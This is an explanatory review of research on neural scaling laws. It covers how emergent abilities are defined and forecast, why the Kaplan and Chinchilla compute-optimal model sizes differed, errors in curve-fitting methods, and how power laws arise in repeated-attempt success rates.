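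In a broader survey, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from loss. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) came close to the simplest pattern, a straight line after a transformation such as exponentiating the loss. On the other 28, scores rose late along an S-curve, got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much or showed no clear trend.

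That 39% also depends on the setup. To compare systems trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same validation text. When Lourie and colleagues compared two training collections on a conversational question-answering task, which one looked better depended on whether the validation text was web pages or computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction with scale in one research group's results but followed a clean trend in another's. The groups used different system designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the trend seemed to be missing only because one group's systems covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregular tasks may therefore have regular trends that the original experiments weren't designed to show. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current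 practice and expect that better methods could overcome some of these difficulties.

One way to improve the forecasts is to stop assuming a particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a system's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves.

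A smooth metric doesn't help much if all the small systems score near zero and there is no trend to extend. Wei wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it made the exact-match score predictable, but had seen no substantial evidence of this. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found a way to make the score predictable for some tests by making the questions easier. They gave systems either the opening of a worked solution or a version with some words hidden. In another variant, a stronger system that had seen the solution influenced each token of the answer. Even systems that scored near zero without hints improved smoothly as they were given more help.

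More help had much the same effect as more training compute. In its simplest form, the curve they fitted is:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aC + bH + c)))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are the fitted parameters. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The scores that small systems get with hints are enough to estimate the parameters. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast of a larger system's score without hints.

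Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted this curve to the scores of AI systems that were trained with at most 10^20 computing operations and given hints by a stronger system. They then predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a system trained with 10^23 operations, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%, while a curve fitted to scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Hints from a stronger system gave poor forecasts for the other four families of AI systems in the study, so the researchers used partial solutions as hints instead. Across all five families and three tests, using hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

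These forecasts still depend on a functional form, since they assume that help and compute keep trading off at the same rate at larger scales. They also require a correct worked solution to every question. The number of seeds also mattered. When the researchers averaged several training runs at most sizes, the forecasts that used a stronger system had a mean error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points with one run per size.

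### Sharp, unpredictable or discontinuous in mechanism

Researchers have used "emergent" for at least three properties, and an ability can have one without the others.

An ability is sharp if its score rises steeply over a short range of scale. Exact-match arithmetic is sharp in this sense, even though edit distance changes smoothly. But a claim of sharpness is incomplete unless it specifies the metric, the horizontal axis and how the researchers combined different training runs. The evidence for sharp differences between model sizes is much weaker under continuous metrics, where scores on the exams that Du and colleagues tested start rising late and then rise gradually.

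Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the forecasting method and the available data. Researchers could not predict GSM8K accuracy from the unhinted scores of small Delphi systems (the family in the thousandfold forecast), but they could predict it fairly well once they added hints. Many of the tasks in the survey by Lourie and colleagues are still hard to forecast with simple curves, so "emergent" in this sense still applies, but better methods could make any given ability predictable.

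An ability is discontinuous in mechanism if it depends on something inside the system that changes abruptly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such changes in Pythia, a family of language systems whose developers saved many versions during training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

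One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the system, which were at most 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different runs. It came earlier on average in larger systems, and some of the smaller ones never showed it.

Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens the system draws on. At the time of the leap, some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the tokens needed to continue the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues then copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the version saved just before the leap. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the change in attention helped cause the leap. They found similar leaps on three other tasks.

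Abrupt changes of this kind can occur while the overall loss changes smoothly if different abilities appear at different times. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for grammar. Different grammatical abilities improved at different points in training, usually in a continuous measure as well as in accuracy, while the training loss fell smoothly. Abilities may also be unstable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), performance on a special set of tests swung back and forth during training, even when measured by the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers.

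The Pythia experiments provide good evidence that the mechanisms behind some abilities change abruptly, but the tasks were elementary and the systems had fewer than a billion parameters. The experiments also compare points within a training run, whereas the 2022 claims compared finished systems of different sizes. If the timing of a jump varies between runs, the share of finished systems with the ability can still rise gradually with size. For larger systems, *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as an open question which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in mechanism.

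## Why two scaling studies recommended different model sizes

Measuring loss avoids most of the problems with all-or-nothing scores, but two teams that measured it gave developers very different advice on how to use additional computing power for training. One recommended using most of it to train a larger system, and the other recommended splitting it equally between a larger system and more training text.

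The budget, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a system with N parameters that trains on D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the system processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. With C fixed, doubling N therefore halves D. The loss is lowest at the compute-optimal size, which lies between systems too small to make full use of the text and systems too large to be trained on enough of it.

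Both teams assumed that this size follows a power law, N ∝ C^a. Since C is proportional to N times D, the best amount of data must then follow D ∝ C^(1−a). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported an exponent of 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The exponents look fairly close, but they have very different consequences when the budget grows 100-fold:

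| | a = 0.73 | a = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Training tokens | 3.5 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Tokens per parameter | about an eighth as many | unchanged |

The two laws nearly agree for small compute budgets. At about 10^20 operations, both give a best size of roughly one billion parameters. But at 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the budget of DeepMind's Gopher, Kaplan's law gives about 800 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 67 billion.

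Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, which used about the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but two training runs can't establish an exponent. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer from Gopher, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training.

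*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes a way to measure how much compute a wrong allocation wastes. The method assumes Chinchilla's loss formula is true and calculates the least compute that could have reached the same loss. For a system of 800 billion parameters trained with Gopher's compute budget, that minimum is between an eleventh and a seventh of the budget, depending on which published constants the formula uses.

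### Parameters left out of the count

A language system stores a list of d numbers, called an embedding, for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary, so the embeddings contain vd parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of N because the losses of systems with different numbers of layers then fell on a single curve. When embeddings were included, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on N. Excluding them was reasonable for studying how loss depends on size, but it distorted the answer to how a budget should be split.

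Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out why. A system with l layers of width d has about 12ld² parameters outside its embeddings. If designers keep the ratio of width to depth constant, l grows in proportion to d, so this part of the system grows as d³. The embeddings grow only as d, which is the cube root of d³. If N now stands for the non-embedding parameters alone:

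total parameters = N + ωN^(1/3)

Pearce and Song estimated the constant ω at about 47,500 from the designs in the Chinchilla study. They then combined this equation with Hoffmann's loss formula:

loss = E + A/(total parameters)^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no amount of scale can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If one counts all parameters, the formula gives a = β/(α + β), which is 0.51 with the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis that corrected errors in the original fit. If one counts only non-embedding parameters, the best size no longer follows a power law. Its exponent changes with scale, as this table calculated from Pearce and Song's equations shows:

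| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters | Embeddings' share of total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% | 0.54 |
| 100 billion | 220 million | 0.2% | 0.51 |

The exponent fitted to small systems is too high because counting only non-embedding parameters exaggerates how much compute it takes to enlarge them. Going from 1 million to 2 million non-embedding parameters appears to double the compute per token, but the total parameter count rises by only 39%. This makes larger systems look less compute-efficient than they are, so the estimated best size for a small compute budget is too small. For large budgets, the two counts agree, so the estimates are about right. A line fitted through both sets of estimates is therefore too steep.

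Kaplan's systems had between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song simulated 20 systems across this range using the Chinchilla formula, counted only non-embedding parameters and compute, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants.

The simulation relies on extrapolation, since Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted their formula to systems with about 70 million parameters or more. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five tiny systems with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings, so the difference came only from how they counted.

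How parameters are counted also helps explain why the studies disagree about how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla formula gives 0.155 to 0.178. These exponents describe different quantities, because Kaplan's curve falls towards zero and the Chinchilla curve falls towards E. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's type of curve to their simulated data, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

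### Correcting one choice at a time

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) approximately reproduced Kaplan's experiment, then corrected its suspected faults one by one. Their analysis covers more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. For each of 12 compute budgets, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to those sizes.

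The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages. The last two columns extend each power law to Chinchilla's budget.

| Setup | Exponent a | Best size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 3 trillion | 0.01 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 787 billion | 0.18 |
| Last layer counted, warmup shortened | 0.602 | 292 billion | 1.1 |
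| As above, with learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion | 2.9 |
| Last layer counted, warmup shortened, optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion | 16.5 |

The final setup does not include the matched decay, so its improvement over the third row comes from tuning alone. The best sizes are also extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, which was about 23,000 times the largest in the experiment. This is why a fall in the exponent from 0.835 to 0.497 reduces the best size by a factor of about 40.

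The last layer turns the system's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so it has vd parameters, the same number as the embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer's operations out of their compute estimate. That omits 93.5% of the parameters used in computation in Porian and colleagues' smallest system and 8.4% in their largest.

**Warmup.** The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training, which they call warmup. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for systems of every size. For small systems, this was at least as long as the training run that would have made the best use of compute. Those systems had to train on extra text to finish the warmup, which made the best amount of data look too large at small compute budgets.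 The best amount of data then appeared to grow slowly as budgets rose, so it seemed that most of the added compute should go toward making systems larger. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

After warmup, developers often reduce the learning rate again, which is called decay. Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that the two studies disagreed because Kaplan's decay schedule was designed for runs of about 130 billion tokens and wasn't adjusted for shorter ones. Matching the decay to each run reduced the loss substantially, but it lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The improvement was similar for models of every size, so it had little effect on which size was best.

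Kaplan's setup processed about 524,000 tokens before each parameter update, so at small compute budgets the best models received only a few hundred updates. When Porian and colleagues tuned the number of tokens per update, the learning rate and another optimizer setting separately for each model size, the exponent fell to 0.497 and the predicted best size came within 15% of Chinchilla's.

The uncounted layer, long warmup and poor tuning each made the fitted line steeper because they affect small systems most. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets but barely changed it at the largest.

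Porian and colleagues tuned their settings using runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio, so the tuning could have biased the result toward Chinchilla's. To check this, they estimated the results with ideal settings at every ratio, using the smaller budgets for which they had enough data. The exponent moved from 0.483 to 0.457, further from Kaplan's. The same sequence of corrections gave similar results on a second dataset, where the exponent fell from 0.864 to 0.518.

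### How far the two explanations agree

Both studies identify the uncounted vocabulary parameters, but not learning-rate decay, as a major cause of the difference. In Pearce and Song's small experiment, using several decay schedules per system instead of one raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, though it should have fallen if Hoffmann's explanation were correct.

Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much of the gap the counting method explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to the counting method together with the small scale of Kaplan's models. Porian and colleagues applied their corrections in sequence. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent by 0.13 out of a total drop of 0.34, and the changes to warmup and tuning lowered it by about 0.10 each.

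Part of this difference comes from the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute they would have needed with smaller batches (fewer tokens per update). Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted figure, while Porian and colleagues began by reproducing the unadjusted one. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept the long warmup and left the last layer out of the compute count, they got 0.72. This result supports Kaplan's adjustment and means that poor tuning mainly explains the drop from 0.88 to 0.73, not the further drop to 0.50.

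The effect of warmup is harder to reconcile with Pearce and Song's simulation. If warmup contributed to the 0.73 exponent, the way parameters were counted should produce a lower exponent on its own, but in the simulation it produced 0.74 to 0.78. The range of model sizes may explain this, because the effect of the counting method depends heavily on how many very small models the fit includes, and the simulation went down to 790 parameters. Pearce and Song also suspect that differences in optimization made their simulated exponents slightly too high.

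Porian and colleagues' breakdown is better supported because they retrained systems at roughly Kaplan's scale, using about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiment. Pearce and Song's algebra is more useful for predicting when the problem will occur. It implies that leaving something out of N doesn't change the exponent if its share is the same at every size, because the omission only multiplies N by a constant. For example, when Porian and colleagues included the operations that attention uses to compare tokens, the effective size of their systems rose by a fairly steady 10% to 21%. The exponent barely changed, from 0.497 to 0.505, though the predicted best size rose from 77 billion to 94 billion.

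### Faults in the analysis and faults in the experiment

The effect of leaving embedding parameters out of the count is an artifact of the fit in the strict sense, because anyone with Kaplan's training records could have added them, recalculated the compute and fitted the line again. The range of model sizes in the fit was also a choice in the analysis. By Pearce and Song's equations, fitting only the systems above 100 million non-embedding parameters would have given an exponent of about 0.6 or less, even without counting the embeddings, and this would have shown that the trend was curved.

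Warmup and tuning are different because they changed the data. Kaplan's team recorded the losses of its small systems accurately, but better training would have lowered them. Changing the curve or the count could not recover those lower losses from the records, so the systems had to be trained again. By Porian and colleagues' figures, a little over a third of the fall from 0.835 to 0.497 comes from correcting an artifact of the fit, and the rest comes from correcting how the systems were trained.

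The distinction affects which checks can find a problem. Refitting the data by another method would not have exposed the problem with the parameter count or the one with the warmup. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studied models whose units send pulses as neurons do, estimated the exponent by two methods. With embeddings left out, one method gave 0.748 and the other 0.745. This agreement shows that the fitting method hardly matters, but it cannot reveal a problem with the count, because both methods use the same count as input.

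One of Kaplan's conclusions still held after all these corrections. Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that a developer who wants the lowest loss for a given budget should stop training well before the loss stops improving. They disagreed with Kaplan only about how much text to train the system on before stopping.

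## Errors from the fitted form and the fitting method

Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with Kaplan, but their own three estimates of the compute-optimal model size didn't fully agree. At Gopher's compute budget, one method gave 67 billion parameters, another a similar figure, and the third 40 billion. The team built Chinchilla at the upper end of this range. The methods used overlapping sets of training runs, so much of the gap probably came from differences in how the runs were analyzed.

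In one method, researchers track each system's loss during training and record which size has the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the parabola method, they choose a few compute budgets (here, nine), train systems of many sizes at each budget, and fit a parabola to each budget's losses as a function of log N. The lowest point of the parabola is the estimated best size for that budget. In both methods, they then fit a power law to the best sizes. In the parametric fit, they instead fit a single formula to all the final losses. Later researchers found faults in the parametric fit and the parabola method.

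### An optimizer that stopped too early

The formula in the parametric fit is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the AI system's loss and E, as before, is the part that scale can't remove. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. At the best size, a developer gains nothing by shifting a little compute from parameters to text or back, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best size for any budget:

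N = G·(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α + β))

There is no such shortcut for finding the five constants, so an optimizer has to start from a guess, adjust the constants step by step to reduce the fitting loss, and stop when the improvements become negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss, which squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. They started the optimizer from a grid of guesses and kept the best result.

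The Chinchilla paper offered an explanation for why this method favored smaller systems. The best size seemed to grow more slowly at high budgets, and the Huber loss was treating many of the low-budget runs as outliers. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found a more mundane cause. They recovered the data from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper with one dot per training run. Each dot's position gave the system's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They set aside five runs with very little text per parameter and unusually high losses, then fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

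| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Epoch's refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

Putting both sets of constants into the equation for N shows how much the recommended size changes:

| Compute budget (operations) | Best size, Hoffmann's fit | Tokens per parameter | Best size, Epoch's refit | Tokens per parameter |
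|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.77 billion | 28 | 0.85 billion | 23 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Gopher) | 40 billion | 59 | 72 billion | 18 |
| 5.76 × 10^25 | 330 billion | 88 | 770 billion | 16 |

The two fits nearly agree at 10^20 operations, which is within the range of the experiments, but differ more as the budget grows. With the refitted constants, the parametric fit agrees with the other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

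The optimizer had stopped before reaching the best fit. It was set to stop once improvements fell below a preset size, but Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting loss over the training runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

The paper also printed rounded constants, such as 0.28 for β, which a comment in its source files gave as 0.2849. That difference makes the data penalty about 13% too large for a system trained on 100 billion tokens, and the rounded constants lower the best size at Gopher's budget from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit between the published formula and the data, but early stopping caused most of the error in the recommended size.

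Hoffmann and colleagues reported a suspiciously narrow 80% confidence interval for the exponent a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Epoch's interval is about 0.05 wide, which is 50 times as wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the published precision would take about 50² times the 240 runs Epoch analyzed, or 600,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, but the optimizer barely moved from its starting point in each refit, so the refits gave nearly the same result and the interval came out too narrow.

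Both analyses used the same formula and fitting criterion, but one optimizer had not finished, so the disagreement was not between two defensible specifications. The practical effect would have been modest, though, because loss changes slowly near the best size. If Epoch's constants are right, a developer who spent Gopher's budget on a system with 40 billion parameters instead of 72 billion would waste about 11% of the compute.

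### Good fits with different forecasts

Even a careful fit may leave the constants poorly determined. When the Epoch researchers put the five unusual runs back in, B rose from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of more than 60,000, while the exponent a changed only from 0.513 to 0.512. Errors in the constants can offset each other, so a calculation that depends on certain combinations of them may still be reliable.

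Forecasts of the loss itself are less reliable. Over the range of the data, a high floor E with a steep decline can look much like a lower floor with a gentler decline, and the two curves diverge only at larger scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the size of this ambiguity. They used branch and bound, which divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting loss in each box. If that bound is higher than the lowest fitting loss found so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats. This finds the best possible fit to within a chosen tolerance, which an ordinary optimizer cannot guarantee.

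They applied this to four published datasets, including the rebuilt Chinchilla data. A standard search from 3,125 starting points returned fits whose fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. They then looked for other fits at least as good as the one the standard search returned, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest training budget in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

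Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, because many different fits can match a loss that is well above the minimum. Better optimization won't always remove the spread. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the lowest fitting loss still implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 75.

The choice of training runs also affects the fit. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, which makes the two penalties hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the runs. On text from Wikipedia, the fitted value of A was 4.26 million with one and 239 with the other.

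The formula may also be wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the formula predicted held-out losses from the rebuilt Chinchilla data less accurately than a neural network or kernel regression, a flexible method that assumes no particular formula. But the exponents for dividing a compute budget were about the same.

### The wrong minimum from a perfect experiment

The parabola method needs no elaborate optimizer, which helps explain why it is popular at companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it can give the wrong answer even when the data contain no noise. They fitted parabolas to losses calculated directly from the Chinchilla formula, so they knew the true best sizes.

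The error comes from the shape of the curve. Let N* be the true best size and w = ln(N/N*), so that w is 0 at the best size and positive for larger systems. With compute fixed, the formula becomes:

L − E ∝ β·e^(−αw) + α·e^(βw)

If α equals β, the curve is symmetric and the fitted parabola has its minimum in the right place. If α is larger than β, the curve rises more steeply towards small systems than towards large ones. A parabola is equally steep on both sides, so the best-fitting one has its minimum too far towards the gentler side, which makes the estimated best size too large.

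How far the minimum moves depends on the range of sizes tested. Suppose a researcher tests 15 sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, from e^(−h) to e^h times the best size. Expanding the curve around w = 0 and fitting a parabola by least squares gives:

shift in ln N ≈ (α − β)·h²/9

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, Czech and colleagues found an error of 0.3% in the predicted number of tokens when the tested sizes ranged from half to twice the best one, and 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one. When α was three times β, as in some published studies of other kinds of data, the error over the widest range was 23%.

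The compute budget doesn't appear in this expression, so every estimated best size is too large by the same percentage. This shifts the whole line but leaves the exponent correct, so a researcher who checked only the exponent would miss the error.

Real experiments can also go wrong because nobody knows the best size beforehand, and the tested sizes may all be on one side of it. Czech and colleagues simulated this with α equal to β, so that the curve was symmetric. When the tests were off-center by the same factor at every budget, the fitted exponent was again correct, but the estimated best sizes were wrong. When the tests drifted further off-center as budgets grew, the exponent was wrong too. Testing a narrower range of sizes made this error worse but reduces the error from asymmetry, so no single width is best for both. On the highly asymmetric formula, the combined error reached 35%.

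Czech and colleagues then repeated Meta's parabola fit for Llama 3, Meta's family of language systems, using data points read off a figure in Meta's paper. They obtained the same exponent as Meta. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 system, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the parabola fit put the optimal number of tokens about 60% higher than a parametric fit to the same data did. If the parametric fit is right, following the parabola would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million) at $2 per chip-hour.

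The parabola's shape does not explain all of this, since the fitted exponents for Llama 3 are nearly equal. A simulation with those exponents, narrow test ranges and a threefold drift produced a waste of only 0.2%. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from irregularities in the actual data. When Czech and colleagues removed badly centered points and budgets where the curve was too flat to show a clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed. The same cleaning reduced the estimated waste on the Chinchilla data from 37.9% to 12.5%.

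The estimate also assumes that the parametric fit is correct, and that fit can be unstable. On the Llama 3 data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that a standard search from 32 starting points did better than one from 3,125.

Czech and colleagues recommend a parametric fit that is easier to optimize. When α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three constants exactly. The optimizer then searches over two exponents instead of all five constants. In 9,216 noisy simulations with asymmetric curves and drifting tests, the largest error in a was 34% with this method, 44% with Hoffmann's version of the parametric fit, 296% with a parametric fit from one random starting point, and 716% with the parabola method.

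### Which parts of the Chinchilla advice survive

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested the Chinchilla paper's scaling advice against another problem. The paper lists the parameter count and dimensions of each of its 50 systems, but a standard formula applied to those dimensions gives a count that differs from the listed one for every system. The differences average 7.4% and reach 15.2%. A modified formula matches the listed count for 44 of the 50.

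When the researchers refitted the data with each of the three sets of counts, none of the five constants changed significantly. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter and varied slightly less across budgets with the standard formula than with the published counts.

They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying them all by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant across budgets. Adding the same number to every count distorted the results more, because it changes small systems' counts proportionally more than large ones'. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to depend on the budget. Leaving embeddings out of the counts has a similar effect.

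The advice to increase parameters and text at about the same rate has therefore held up well after changing the fitting method, running the optimization to completion and using a different parameter count. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain, because Epoch's refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 at compute budgets of 10^26 operations or more.

The estimated optimal ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on which runs go into the fit. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted three collections of training runs, including the rebuilt Chinchilla data. For budgets above 10^22 operations, the estimated optimum was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. Researchers who test only ratios near the one they expect may therefore get that ratio as their result.

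### A power law made by averaging

A power law can also appear in an average when none of the things being averaged follows one. This happens when AI systems get many attempts at each problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave one system up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Across several kinds of problem, they could often describe the average success rate after k attempts like this:

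average success ≈ e^(−c·k^(−b)), where c and b are positive constants

When failures are rare, this is nearly the same as saying that the average failure rate is c·k^(−b), a power law.

That is odd, because the failure rate on any single problem should fall much faster. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which declines exponentially with k. At p = 0.5, ten attempts reduce the chance of failure to about 0.1%.

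Now suppose that p varies between problems and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range:

average failure = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

For large k this is very close to 1/k, a power law with an exponent of −1, so doubling the number of attempts only halves the failures. The table compares this with two other sets of problems that have the same average success rate on the first attempt.

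| Attempts | All problems have p = 0.5 | p spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^(−31) | 5 × 10^(−15) | 0.01 |

The power law requires the set to include problems with p very close to zero. Variation in difficulty alone isn't enough, since difficulty also varies widely in the middle column, which doesn't follow a power law. After 100 attempts, the system has almost certainly solved every problem of moderate difficulty, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining failures come from the 1% of problems with p below 0.01. As k grows, the remaining failures come from fewer and harder problems.

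Other power laws arise in the same way. Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), with a constant of proportionality C. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so:

average failure ≈ ∫₀^∞ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The last step uses the substitution u = kp, and Γ(b) doesn't depend on k. The even spread is the case b = 1. With b = 0.5, very hard problems are more common, and doubling the number of attempts removes only 29% of the failures.

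Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved this result and, under mild conditions, its converse. The converse is that if average failure follows a power law with exponent −b, the density of problems near p = 0 must be proportional to p^(b−1). *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds that when very hard problems are so rare that their density vanishes faster than any power of p, average failure falls faster than any power law.

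Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on existing data from Pythia systems attempting 128 math problems and from attempts to get leading AI systems to comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rates mostly followed power laws, and the estimated success rates had the pile-up near zero that the explanation requires. The exception was a small version of Llama 3, whose average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Every harmful request succeeded on that system at least once within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard cases to slow the decline.

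The power law correctly describes the average, but it does not imply that repeated attempts yield slow progress on a typical problem. The exponent describes how many problems are nearly impossible for a particular system. Deleting those problems from the benchmark would replace the power law with an exponential decline without changing the AI system.

This makes forecasting hard because the outcome depends on problems that may have no successes in the data. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution of p that matches the number of problems with no recorded success, then calculating average failure from it. On synthetic data, this method's error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes.

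The distribution's shape near zero is still an assumption. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that n attempts per problem reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. The failure rate after k attempts depends on the averages up to p^k, so if k is larger than n, even unlimited problems can't determine it. The table shows this for n = 1, where all three sets have a failure rate of one half. The paper recommends reading any such forecast alongside the full range of forecasts that fit the same counts.

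### What scaling papers leave out

Readers can check for faults like these only if researchers report how they did the fit. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, most about language systems, and counted how many gave the necessary details.

| Detail | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
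| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved versions of the AI systems | 17 |

Fifteen papers didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute, although that choice alone can change the best size substantially. Most also reported no meaningful test of the fitted law. Among those that did, the usual test was whether the law extrapolated to systems a few orders of magnitude larger.

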